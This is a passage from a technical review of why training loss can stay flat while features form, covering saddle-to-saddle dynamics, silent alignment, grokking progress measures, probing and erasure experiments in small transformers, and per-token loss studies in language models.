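The proofs cover less than the experiments. The theorem for ordinary ReLU networks requires batches of about n^k examples, which are large enough to reveal the relevant bits in one step. To study long plateaus, Barak and colleagues analysed a simpler model. It splits the input into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums. On average, only the relevant weights receive a gradient, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others.

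Suppose there are four blocks of 100 bits and every weight starts at 1. A relevant weight w then grows at the rate w³. The error stays above 49% until w reaches 5, which takes 96% of the time needed for perfect accuracy. The relevant weights grow throughout, but the other 99 bits in each block mask their effect on the error until near the end.

However, only the error plateaus here. The loss in the theorem is minus the average of label times output, which here equals −w⁴, and it falls from −1 to −625 before the error drops below 49%. The experiments also show flat curves under standard losses, but this proof does not cover them.

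### Direction changes before size

Very small initial weights can keep the loss flat. One example is a network with one hidden unit and the output a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). The inputs are independent with variance one, and the label is x₁. Training starts at a = w₂ = 0.001 and w₁ = 0, so the unit responds only to the irrelevant input.

While the output is negligible, gradient descent on half the squared error raises w₁ at the rate a, raises a at the rate w₁, and leaves w₂ almost unchanged. After time t, w₁ = 0.001 sinh t and a = 0.001 cosh t. The squared cosine of the angle between (w₁, w₂) and the correct direction (1, 0) is tanh² t, which does not depend on the starting size of the weights. The output does depend on the starting size, because it contains the product of two small weights, aw₁.

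| Time | Alignment | aw₁ (correct value 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.000002 | 0.999996 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.000014 | 0.99997 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.0055 | 0.989 |
| 7.6 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

If the weights start a thousand times smaller, the first rows of the alignment column stay the same, but the error doesn't reach 0.25 until time 14.5. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateau without slowing the change of direction.

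Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this effect silent alignment. For two-layer linear networks, they calculated that alignment takes a time of about 1/s, where s is how strongly the input and label are related. The loss starts to fall at about (1/s) log(s/σ²), where σ sets the size of the initial weights.

In silent alignment, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) aligns with the labels while it is still small, and afterwards grows only in scale. The trained network makes nearly the same predictions as a kernel predictor built from its final NTK. The network's features form before the loss falls, and the rest of training fits a predictor to them.

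Atanasov and colleagues saw the same order of events in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones. They first whitened the images, transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions. The NTK had aligned by about time 50, and the loss began to fall at around 300.

Without whitening, the features may first turn the wrong way. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₂ and x₁ has four times the variance of x₂. The hidden unit's weights first turn towards (4, 1), because x₁ accounts for more of the variation in the label. They reach the direction (1, 1) only while the loss is falling. In tests on natural images, the less Atanasov and colleagues whitened the data, the more the NTK kept changing as the loss fell.

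Depth also weakens the separation. In linear networks with three or more layers, shrinking the initial weights lengthens the time to align and the time to reduce the loss in the same way, though alignment still came first in the experiments.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved a version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, building on a heuristic account by Maennel and others (2018). If the initial weights are small enough, nearly every unit either turns towards one of a few directions set by the data or stops responding to any training example. All the weights stay small during this phase, so the output stays close to zero.

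These directions can be wrong. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a simple dataset on which early alignment leaves no unit pointing where the network later needs one. Training then gets stuck at a positive loss, however wide the network is and however long it trains. Movement during a plateau can therefore make the features worse for the task.

### Several plateaus in a row

Some loss curves have a series of plateaus, each ending in a sharp drop. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) gives an example with 50 hidden units and two-dimensional data, in which the units first line up with the data and the loss then falls in two steps.

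The usual explanation is saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A saddle is a point where the gradient of the loss is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Training is slow near a saddle because the gradient is small. In the networks above, the point where all weights are zero is a saddle, so training from small weights begins with a plateau. According to *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), a deep linear network leaves this point as if it had only one unit per layer. It then approaches another saddle, where its output depends on a single input direction.

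Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, showed where the later saddles come from. If the best possible network with one hidden unit is given a second unit with all its weights at zero, its outputs don't change and the slope of the loss is still zero, but the new unit could lower the loss if its weights grew.

During each plateau in the loss, the features that will cause the next drop are already forming. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) divides the hidden units into active ones, which determine the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny. Each dormant unit turns towards the direction that best matches the error left by the active units. If a unit's output scales as the size of its weights, s, to the power κ, its direction changes at a rate proportional to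 s^(κ − 2), and its size grows at a rate proportional to s^(κ − 1). A small unit therefore turns much faster than it grows. Once a dormant unit is large enough to affect the output, the loss drops, and the other dormant units turn towards the remaining error.

Kunin and colleagues applied this to modular addition, using a network whose units square their input. They encoded each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. For p = 20, their formula gives a loss of 6.56 at the start, 1.56 after the network learns the strongest wave, 0.31 after the second and zero after the third. Training closely followed this prediction. The usual one-hot encoding contains every frequency at equal strength, so for that encoding the theory does not determine the order in which the network learns them. The network also trained on the whole addition table, so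 there were no unseen pairs to test generalisation on.

The length of the plateaus depends on the type of network. In linear networks, Zhang and colleagues found that later plateaus arise because some directions in the data are stronger than others, and vanish if all directions are equally strong. In networks whose units are quadratic in their input weights, plateaus arise because the unit that starts largest outgrows the rest. For example, if two weights start at 0.001 and 0.0009 and each grows at a rate equal to its own square, the smaller is only 0.009 when the larger reaches 1. Adding units narrows the gaps between starting sizes and shortens these plateaus, as simulations confirmed.

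Targets also differ in how many inputs the network must pick up at once, which *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* calls the leap. A network can learn x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ one input at a time, so its leap is 1. The parity x₁x₂x₃ has no intermediate steps, so its leap is 3. The paper conjectures that learning time grows as the total number of inputs raised to the power of the leap, or squared if the leap is below 2. It proves this for a class of targets with Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks.

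Much of the saddle-to-saddle account is still unproved. Kunin and colleagues proved that their description becomes exact for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, as the initial weights shrink to zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that the saddles and connecting paths exist in general, but their argument that training follows those paths is partly heuristic. They expect it to fail for large random initial weights and, in general, for networks with tanh units. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analysed only the escape from the first saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. The duration of the first plateau is also hard to predict in deeper networks. As the initial weights shrink, it grows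 logarithmically in two-layer linear networks but as a power law in deeper linear ones. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states that earlier work left the duration unclear for deep nonlinear networks.

### A theorem for ordinary gradient descent

In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar proved that alignment and the error after a refit can both improve in the same run before the loss falls. The theorem applies to a two-layer ReLU network in which ordinary gradient descent trains all the weights at once, whereas in Kumar's theorem for polar steps the readout is frozen.

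The labels come from a teacher that depends on r hidden input directions. In the simplest case, each direction contributes (t³ − 3t)/√6, where t is the input's coordinate along it, and the label is the sum of these contributions divided by √r. This cubic is uncorrelated with every linear and quadratic function of the input, so the early signal is weak. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.

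The theorem compares the start of training with a checkpoint inside the plateau.

| Quantity | Start | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | About 1 | About 1 |
| Alignment of the worst-matched direction | At most 0.25 | At least 0.75 |
| Error after a refit | At least 0.9999 | At most 0.601 |

Alignment therefore rises by at least 1/2 and the refit error falls by more than 0.399, while the loss stays within a tolerance chosen in advance. With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, the loss stays between 0.9993 and 1.0007 throughout the plateau. Later in the same run, the loss falls below every value it took on the plateau.

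The refit limits the readout's coefficients and divides each feature by the size of its weights, so weight growth alone cannot improve its outcome. Such growth was a possible explanation for the improvement in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's modular addition experiments. The finding is also stronger than the one for the Recursive Feature Machine, where a refit brought no improvement during the plateau.

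The proof relies on the layer being wide enough that some units happen to start near each of the teacher's directions. These units grow faster than the others and come to dominate the network's output. The output scales with the square of the weights, so if the initial weights are small enough, it is still negligible when this happens.

### Simulations beyond the theorem

Kumar also simulated 21 teachers with 50 random initialisations each. Each teacher depended on two directions. The networks had 16 inputs and 32 hidden units, and their initial weights were typically about 0.000025. A plateau lasted as long as the loss stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 and its largest value was at most 5% above its smallest.

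One teacher multiplied x₂ by SiLU(x₁), where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. By update 200, the average alignment of the worst-matched direction had risen from 0.028 to 0.986, and the refit error had fallen from 0.829 to 0.455. The loss was still close to 1 at that point, and fell to 0.023 on average after 20,000 updates. The theorem does not cover this teacher because it multiplies functions of two directions, so the effect also occurs outside the targets for which Kumar proved it.

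The effect did not appear for every teacher. Across the 21 teachers, the average change in refit error by the end of the plateau ranged from a fall of 0.82 to a rise of 0.02. For teachers that added ReLU, sine or SiLU functions of the two directions, the plateau was short and the numerical calculation could not determine the alignment at its end. Kumar then ran a pilot with 64 inputs and larger initial weights, but found no setting in which the networks reliably learned both directions during the plateau. ReLU, sine and SiLU all have a linear part, which probably gives gradient descent a strong signal that lowers the loss early.

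### What the proof assumes

Kumar's theorem assumes Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions. Gradient descent uses the exact average over this distribution, so there is no finite training set to memorise and no sampling noise. The target must be a sum of cubics, or of cubics damped by a Gaussian factor, and the terms must have nearly equal strengths. A companion theorem allows cubics of unequal strength, but it covers a procedure that projects the features onto the leading AGOP directions before the refit.

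The required sizes are far from those used in practice. For two directions and a failure probability below 10%, the input needs at least 280 coordinates, and even that is not sufficient. The initial weights and the step size may have to be exponentially small in the training time, which is already long. Kumar gives no practical estimate of the width or the number of examples.

Another theorem covers SwiGLU units, which multiply a smooth gate by a second weighted sum and are common in language models. It applies to many more targets, but guarantees only that the leading AGOP direction comes close to the space of the teacher's directions. If the teacher has several directions, the network might have found just one. Kumar did not prove that the loss later falls in this case.

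### How flat the loss is

None of these plateaus is strictly flat, because small gradient descent steps lower the loss whenever they move the weights. In the one-unit example, the loss falls by about 0.003% while the alignment rises from 0 to 0.93. In Kumar's simulations, the program accepted a step only if it lowered the loss, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.

For one direction, a ReLU network and the plain cubic, the formula in Kumar's theorem implies that the loss never drops more than about 0.00000004 below 1 during the plateau. The theorem guarantees a later fall of the same order of magnitude, though simulated networks with two such directions went on to reach an average loss of 0.05.

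Smaller initial weights make the early fall smaller still, but weights of exactly zero would never move.

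## Internal measurements during ordinary training on algorithmic tasks

The proofs that features form early rely on very small initial weights and idealised data. Transformers trained with standard optimisers such as AdamW usually meet neither condition. Researchers have studied what happens inside these transformers during a plateau by training them on tasks such as addition and graph search. Each task can be solved by a known algorithm, so researchers know which intermediate results to look for in the model.

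### Working backwards from a finished network

Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that had already learned addition modulo 113. The model first turns each number into an embedding, a list of 128 values. They split the embeddings into waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible strength. Later steps in the model made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

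For frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. Its middle layers combine the pairs using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. The final layers then score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other.

A single frequency can give a wrong answer nearly the same score as the correct one. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps out of 113 is almost a full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only 1.4.

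Nanda and colleagues checked this account by replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. The test loss improved from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This fits their finding that deleting the key frequencies reduces the network's performance to chance.

### Restricted and excluded loss

After identifying the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues computed two progress measures on earlier checkpoints of the same run. Progress measures are quantities taken from a model's internals that change before its loss or accuracy does.

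Restricted loss is the loss when the scores keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low only if the rotation algorithm works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed from the scores. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should barely affect them. A rising excluded loss therefore means that the network now depends on the rotation algorithm even for pairs it had memorised.

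| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Training loss was also flat during circuit formation, so for about 8,000 epochs neither loss visibly improved while the network moved from memorised answers to a general algorithm. This result, in a network trained with AdamW, is close to what Mallinar and colleagues reported for their kernel method. However, Nanda and colleagues don't say how much change they count as "flat", which matters when the training loss is so close to zero.

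The sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, which fits the theory that weight decay drives it. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

The test loss stayed high because the memorised answers interfered with the general algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, describes these answers as noise that badly hampers the algorithm. Test performance jumps during cleanup, once the general algorithm can compete with the memorised answers. Restricted loss starts to fall earlier because it filters out most of this noise.

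### Quiet features

Grokking is a special case, because the network trains on the same examples thousands of times and memorises them first. Naidu and colleagues asked whether features also form without an improvement in loss when a transformer trains on each example at most once. Their ten tasks were binary addition and multiplication, five graph problems, and three sequence problems, such as finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum.

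They trained 18,544 models, between 1,316 and 3,565 per task. For each task, they set a range of compute budgets, mostly from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. At each budget, they tried many model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates, and kept the model with the lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held out from training).

On six of the ten tasks, this loss had a clear slow phase followed by a fast one. For addition and three others, it stayed roughly constant as the budget grew, then dropped to nearly zero. For multiplication and breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of distance from a starting point, it declined gradually before the steep drop. The curves compare separate models with different budgets, but Naidu and colleagues found the same shape within single training runs.

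They then trained linear probes to read intermediate results from the transformer's internal activity. When adding numbers, one such result is the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column overflows. Another is the queue of points still to be explored in breadth-first search. They trained a separate probe for every layer and position on 10,000 examples that the transformer had not seen. At each position, they kept the probe with the lowest training loss and tested it on 1,000 more examples.

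A probe can succeed even on an untrained transformer, because the model's activity already contains information about its input. Naidu and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on models with random weights as a baseline. In the trained models, the probes for several intermediate results beat this baseline while the validation loss had barely moved. The researchers call these results quiet features. Other results became readable only when the loss was already dropping, including the largest sum of any stretch of consecutive numbers ending at the current one, which the standard algorithm for the largest-sum problem updates at every step.

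Features formed at some positions before others. For addition, multiplication and the largest-sum problem, the probes succeeded first at early positions, which hold the least significant digits in the addition task. For breadth-first search, they succeeded first at late positions. The order did not always follow the algorithm, since Naidu and colleagues found pairs of features that appeared together even though one depends on the other. They report the probes' loss rather than their accuracy, so it is hard to judge how reliably a probe could have recovered a carry from a model during the plateau.

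### Why half a calculation need not lower the loss

Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing. Binary addition shows how this can work. Each output digit depends on a digit from each number and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1. A model that represents the carry perfectly but neither digit is still right only half the time, so its loss on that output is log 2, or 0.693, the same as for random guessing.

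A model that uses both digits but ignores the carry does only slightly better. In the second column the carry is 1 a quarter of the time, so the model is right 75% of the time. The chance of a carry approaches one half in later columns. By the fourth column the model is right 56% of the time, and its loss is 0.685.

The same happens if the model improves on all three bits together. The table assumes that the model's errors on the three bits are independent and that its confidence is calibrated.

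| Accuracy on each bit | Accuracy on the output | Loss on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 65% | 51.4% | 0.693 |
| 80% | 60.8% | 0.670 |
| 90% | 75.6% | 0.556 |
| 99% | 97.1% | 0.133 |

Raising accuracy on every bit from 50% to 65% lowers the loss by less than 0.001, while raising it from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by 0.42. Sparse parity is hard for a similar reason.

This explains a plateau in a single output digit but not in the whole task. A 16-bit sum has 17 digits and an end marker, and the loss is averaged over all 18. Fully computing one more digit would lower this average by about 0.04. If the carries in the early columns were reliable during the plateau, the model must have lacked something else in those columns, such as the digits themselves or the step that combines them with the carry.

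### What erasing a feature adds

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present, if the model stores it in a form the probe cannot detect.

To test for use, Naidu and colleagues changed the model's activity as little as possible while leaving the probe undecided between its two answers. If the probe computes w·x + b from the activity x, the new activity is

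x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²) w.

For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), this gives (0.8, −0.6), where the probe outputs zero. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a control in which random directions were erased from the same models.

| Task | Carry erased | Next digit of the first number erased |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | −50.4 | −92.7 |
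| Addition, 64 bits | −75.1 | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | −20.3 | −0.05 |

Erasing the queue in breadth-first search cost 43.6 points. In the largest-sum problem, erasing whether the previous number was negative cost 4.1.

The results for the carry are good evidence that these models use it. The control rules out that erasing any direction would have done as much damage, but the carry direction may also hold other information that the model needs. The results for the next digit are harder to interpret, because the damage from erasing it in the addition task varied so widely with the length of the numbers. A second copy stored elsewhere, like those Jiang found, could explain the case where erasing it did no damage.

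The timing is a bigger problem for the claim about plateaus. The erasure tests used addition models that had long since solved the task, so they show that a finished model needs the carry. The probes show that the carry was readable in models still on the plateau. Neither result shows that the early carry led to the later drop in loss, and the finished model may not even use the same representation of it. For many quiet features, the probe's loss rose again after the model's loss dropped, though it stayed below the baseline. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched to a different way of storing these features.

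*Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the same distinction for attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions. Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs it, but showing that the head's formation produced the ability requires intervening during training.

### Intervening during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025) made such interventions in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. Their main task is a moving sum, in which a small transformer reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and must produce 16 outputs. The first output copies the first number, and each later one is the sum of the current and previous numbers modulo 17. For an input that begins 3, 5, 16, the outputs begin 3, 8, 4. Each training step uses 256 new sequences, so the training and test losses are practically the same.

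The transformer has one attention layer, which sets how much each earlier position contributes to the current one. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention, ignoring signs, that falls on the positions the correct answer depends on. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and it grew notably between steps 50 and 150 while the loss barely fell.

Attention to the right inputs lowers the loss only slightly until the model can combine them. Without information about either number, the best possible loss on a sum is about 2.83. Exact information about one of them lowers this only to 2.77, because the sum can still take 16 of the 17 values.

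The features got worse before they improved. By about step 50, roughly 80% of the model's outputs were the same as the next one, and its internal activity pointed in nearly the same direction across output positions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither pattern was present at the start of training. The only exception was the first output, which requires only copying and was learned early.

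Gopalani and Hu found similar partial solutions in other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the model first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. When rearranging a list into a given order, it first produced the right numbers in the wrong order. The loss did not plateau on a task whose correct output was one number repeated 16 times, which suggests that repetition is easy to learn.

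They then scaled the attention during training. Multiplying it by ten at the correct positions from the first step made the model learn faster, and the similarity between positions peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. The plateau disappeared when they copied the embeddings and attention weights from a trained model, froze them and trained the remaining layers from scratch. It remained when they copied only the embeddings and output layer, or only the layers that process each position separately.

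These experiments are better evidence about the plateau than erasing features from a finished model, because they changed the time at which the loss fell. They show that slow learning of attention prolongs the plateau in this task. However, the frozen weights give the model part of the solution, so the test with them is only weak evidence of how much the attention learned by step 100 of an ordinary run contributes to the drop.

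Gopalani and Hu also found the repetition and near-parallel activity in language models early in training. In the openly released OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600. The researchers did not check for progress in attention, so these results do not show that language models make the same hidden progress.

### Can a progress measure give advance warning?

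All of these measurements use knowledge that someone watching for a new ability would lack. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to keep. Naidu and colleagues needed a textbook algorithm to know which quantities to probe for, and Gopalani and Hu needed to know which inputs each output depends on. The measures help explain a jump after it has happened, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot predict when one will occur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nearly all the evidence for early warning from a model's internals is retrospective. Researchers usually analyse the completed mechanism, then apply the resulting measure to saved checkpoints.

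Some measures can be used without analysing the task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that its measures, which split a network into representation and readout, reveal hidden progress on sparse parity, modular addition and related operations. However, they provide less information than task-specific measures about what the network has learned.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) goes further and proposes a way to predict when grokking will occur, using spectral entropy. This is high when a matrix has many directions of similar strength and low when a few dominate. In the paper's experiments, the threshold linked to grokking varied by less than 3% between random seeds. The proposed method is to find the threshold for a new task in a short pilot run, then use a formula to predict when the full run will grok. This would predict grokking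 in the full run before it happens, but presumably only after the ability had already appeared in the pilot.

Researchers disagree about how much warning such measures give. According to *ILDR* (2026), spectral measures generally give little, and the size of the weights usually changes only at the transition or after it. The paper proposes measuring how cleanly a network's internal activity separates the classes. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses an alarm rule from earlier work, which requires the signal to exceed both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum. Researchers can apply this rule during training, but they can compute a measure based on the finished solution only once the model has reached that solution.

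Knowing the solution in advance does not guarantee a warning either. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained small networks to tell whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. The correct answers form a checkerboard on the 48 × 48 grid of all pairs, so Lin and Wang could define restricted loss from the rule itself, by keeping only the checkerboard part of the network's output.

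They compared this measure with others on four runs that showed clear grokking. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the entire plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. That lead is very short compared with the delay before generalisation. In one example run, the network fitted its training pairs at epoch 375 but didn't reach 95% test accuracy until around epoch 9,600. The total movement of the weights, a measure taken from the work on sparse parity, levelled off early. The share of activity in the last hidden layer that matched the checkerboard stayed near zero until the network generalised.

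The comparison shows that the complete rule appeared late, but its parts may have formed earlier without registering on the checkerboard measures. To solve the task, a network could first work out whether each number is even and then compare the two results. Neither result alone determines the answer, so a network that had learned only the separate results would score close to zero on these measures.

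Lin and Wang found an earlier change by another method. They adjusted the weight decay by up to 5% of its usual value for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the adjustment had no consistent relation to the shift in timing. From about epoch 5,000 in the example run, stronger decay reliably brought generalisation forward and weaker decay postponed it, and larger adjustments shifted it further. Across the experiments on this task, this pattern was present roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. The overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau, so a slow shrinking of the weights does not explain the pattern.

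This method cannot give advance warning of generalisation, because checking whether the delays are in order requires training every altered copy until it generalises. The example run alone required 3,310 copies. The result also concerns the network's response to weight decay, and that response could change without any improvement in the network's features.

The choice of runs also limits the comparison. Of 1,000 networks trained on this task, 177 reached 95% test accuracy, and 105 of those also had a long plateau and a sharp rise. Lin and Wang took their examples from these 105, which may be the runs least likely to show early signs. They did not report the progress measures for the 823 networks that fell short of 95%. False alarms are a real possibility, since circulant deviation can be zero in a kernel method that never generalises. To work as a warning, a measure would have to change early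 in the networks that later generalise and stay unchanged in the rest.

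## Observations of language models and of animals

The transformers in these experiments each learned one small task, so their loss measured progress on that task alone. A language model learns many skills at once by predicting the next token of ordinary text, and its loss is an average over all tokens. This average can stay flat while the loss on a particular skill falls, so a flat curve is weaker evidence of hidden progress in a language model than in a transformer trained on one small task.

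### What the average hides

Suppose a skill affects 0.1% of tokens, and the model's loss on those tokens falls by 1 nat (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). The model's probability for the correct token is then about 2.7 times as high, which is a large improvement, but the average loss falls by only 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 nats. If the loss on all other tokens rises by about 0.001 nats, the average stays the same.

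In this example, you could see the progress by measuring the loss on the right tokens. Mallinar and colleagues make a stronger claim, which requires the loss on the skill itself to be flat.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The drop for a given token came at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, but the timing varied widely between tokens. The average loss therefore follows a smooth curve. If the losses on 1,000 tokens each drop by 2 nats at different times, each drop lowers the average by only 0.002 nats.

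Wang and colleagues also used the timing to choose training data. When they gave more weight to texts with many tokens whose loss was due to drop between steps 2,000 and 3,800, the validation loss fell 11% faster. But they measured losses, not features, so we don't know what happens inside the model while a token's loss is still high. Useful features may be forming, or the model may not yet have seen enough relevant text.

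Average loss can also fall while a particular skill gets worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks Pythia 160M, a small open language model, on a test of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Accuracy fell below chance early in training and then recovered. Meanwhile, the average loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills emerge in a consistent order across model families, but that the average loss does not reveal this order.

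### Changes that cancel within a single token

Even the loss on one token can combine the effects of several changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) divided each change in loss among the directions in which the weights moved. To a first approximation, a direction's share is the slope of the loss along it multiplied by the distance the weights moved along it. If movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.3 and movement in another raises it by 0.3, the loss stays flat even though both movements affect it. The researchers then grouped tokens whose shares changed at similar times.

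They tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that adds three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched digit positions but not carries. The highest proportion of tokens involving a carry in any group was 51%, compared with 97% with the new method. The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000, and 35.5% of the new groups had their sharpest change after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

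These figures probably overstate how well the method works. It forms separate groups for each of up to 50 directions, which gives it more chances to find a group full of carries. It also discards the tokens whose loss rose along each direction, on average nearly half of them. And every curve has a point of sharpest change, even if that change is small.

In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, Kangaslahti and colleagues found pairs of token groups in which one improved as the other got worse. One pair was phrases that rename the noun before them and similar-looking phrases in lists. This is good evidence that improvements and setbacks offset each other during smooth stretches of training. However, the share of the loss attributed to a direction is not the loss of any model that one could run, so the method does not show that the model had better features at the same loss.

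### Delayed generalisation in pretraining

Grokking is hard to define for language models, which are trained on most of their text only once and have no fixed set of examples to memorise. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", counting a model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They called a pair "exposed" if the key phrase from either sentence appeared word for word in the training text.

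On five grammatical patterns, models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs between 100 and 900 steps before they did on unexposed pairs. For each of these patterns, the lag in at least two runs was longer than random splits of the same sizes would explain. A sixth pattern showed no lag. Models with 35 million and 130 million parameters generally behaved the same way.

Exposure may not be the cause, because phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, and the random splits do not control for this. The researchers also counted exposure over all 2,000 steps, so some of the exposed phrases may have appeared only after a model had learned the pattern.

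In these runs, the training loss fell smoothly and the gap in log-probability between the two sentences generally widened as accuracy rose, so neither kind of loss was flat. Attention to the relevant words changed over the same period, but this does not show that the features improved before the predictions did.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a delay in OLMoE, a much larger model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, meaning each layer sends its input to only a few of many subnetworks. They examined ten checkpoints and selected training examples whose loss had become low and then stayed close to its final value. After that, similar examples took increasingly similar routes through the experts, except in the last layer, and accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later.

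The number of edits needed to turn one route into another correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98 in four subject areas. The correlations for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. These correlations are weak evidence because they come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. The examples were also selected on the condition that their loss was flat. Muckatira and colleagues object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the benchmark results may not reflect pretraining alone.

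Features seen in grokking can begin to form early in training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that wave-like representations of numbers, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, grew smoothly from the start of language pretraining. Other internal changes come later. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that the representations of OLMo2 7B became more compressed as the loss began to level off, though the loss was still falling slowly.

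### A flat loss on the skill itself

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) studied a case where the loss on the skill was flat. Wilam examined OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model trained on code, at 35 points between 4 billion and 2 trillion training tokens. Python's grammar sometimes determines the next token, such as the colon after "for x in y". For 16 constructs, the loss at such positions reached its floor within the first 4% of training. Over the remaining 96%, 20 of the 24 loss curves were flat and four rose.

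For each construct, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded to it most strongly. Removing them raised the loss more than removing the same number of random neurons. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. Wilam concludes that the model came to depend more on these neurons while the loss was flat. But the 95% intervals for the last two figures run from 0.03 to 0.66 and from 0.10 to 0.70, so the increase during the flat stretch is uncertain.

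The set of neurons kept changing until the end of training. Only 14% of those identified at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at 2 trillion, and by that point removing the earlier set did not clearly do more damage than removing random neurons. Yet a linear probe identified the constructs with a median accuracy above 99% at all three points where Wilam tested it.

Neuroscientists use the term representational drift for a change in which neurons carry the same information while behaviour stays the same. Drift is not necessarily feature learning. If the new neurons respond to the same property of the input as the old ones, an existing feature has only moved to different neurons.

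### Comparing models at equal loss

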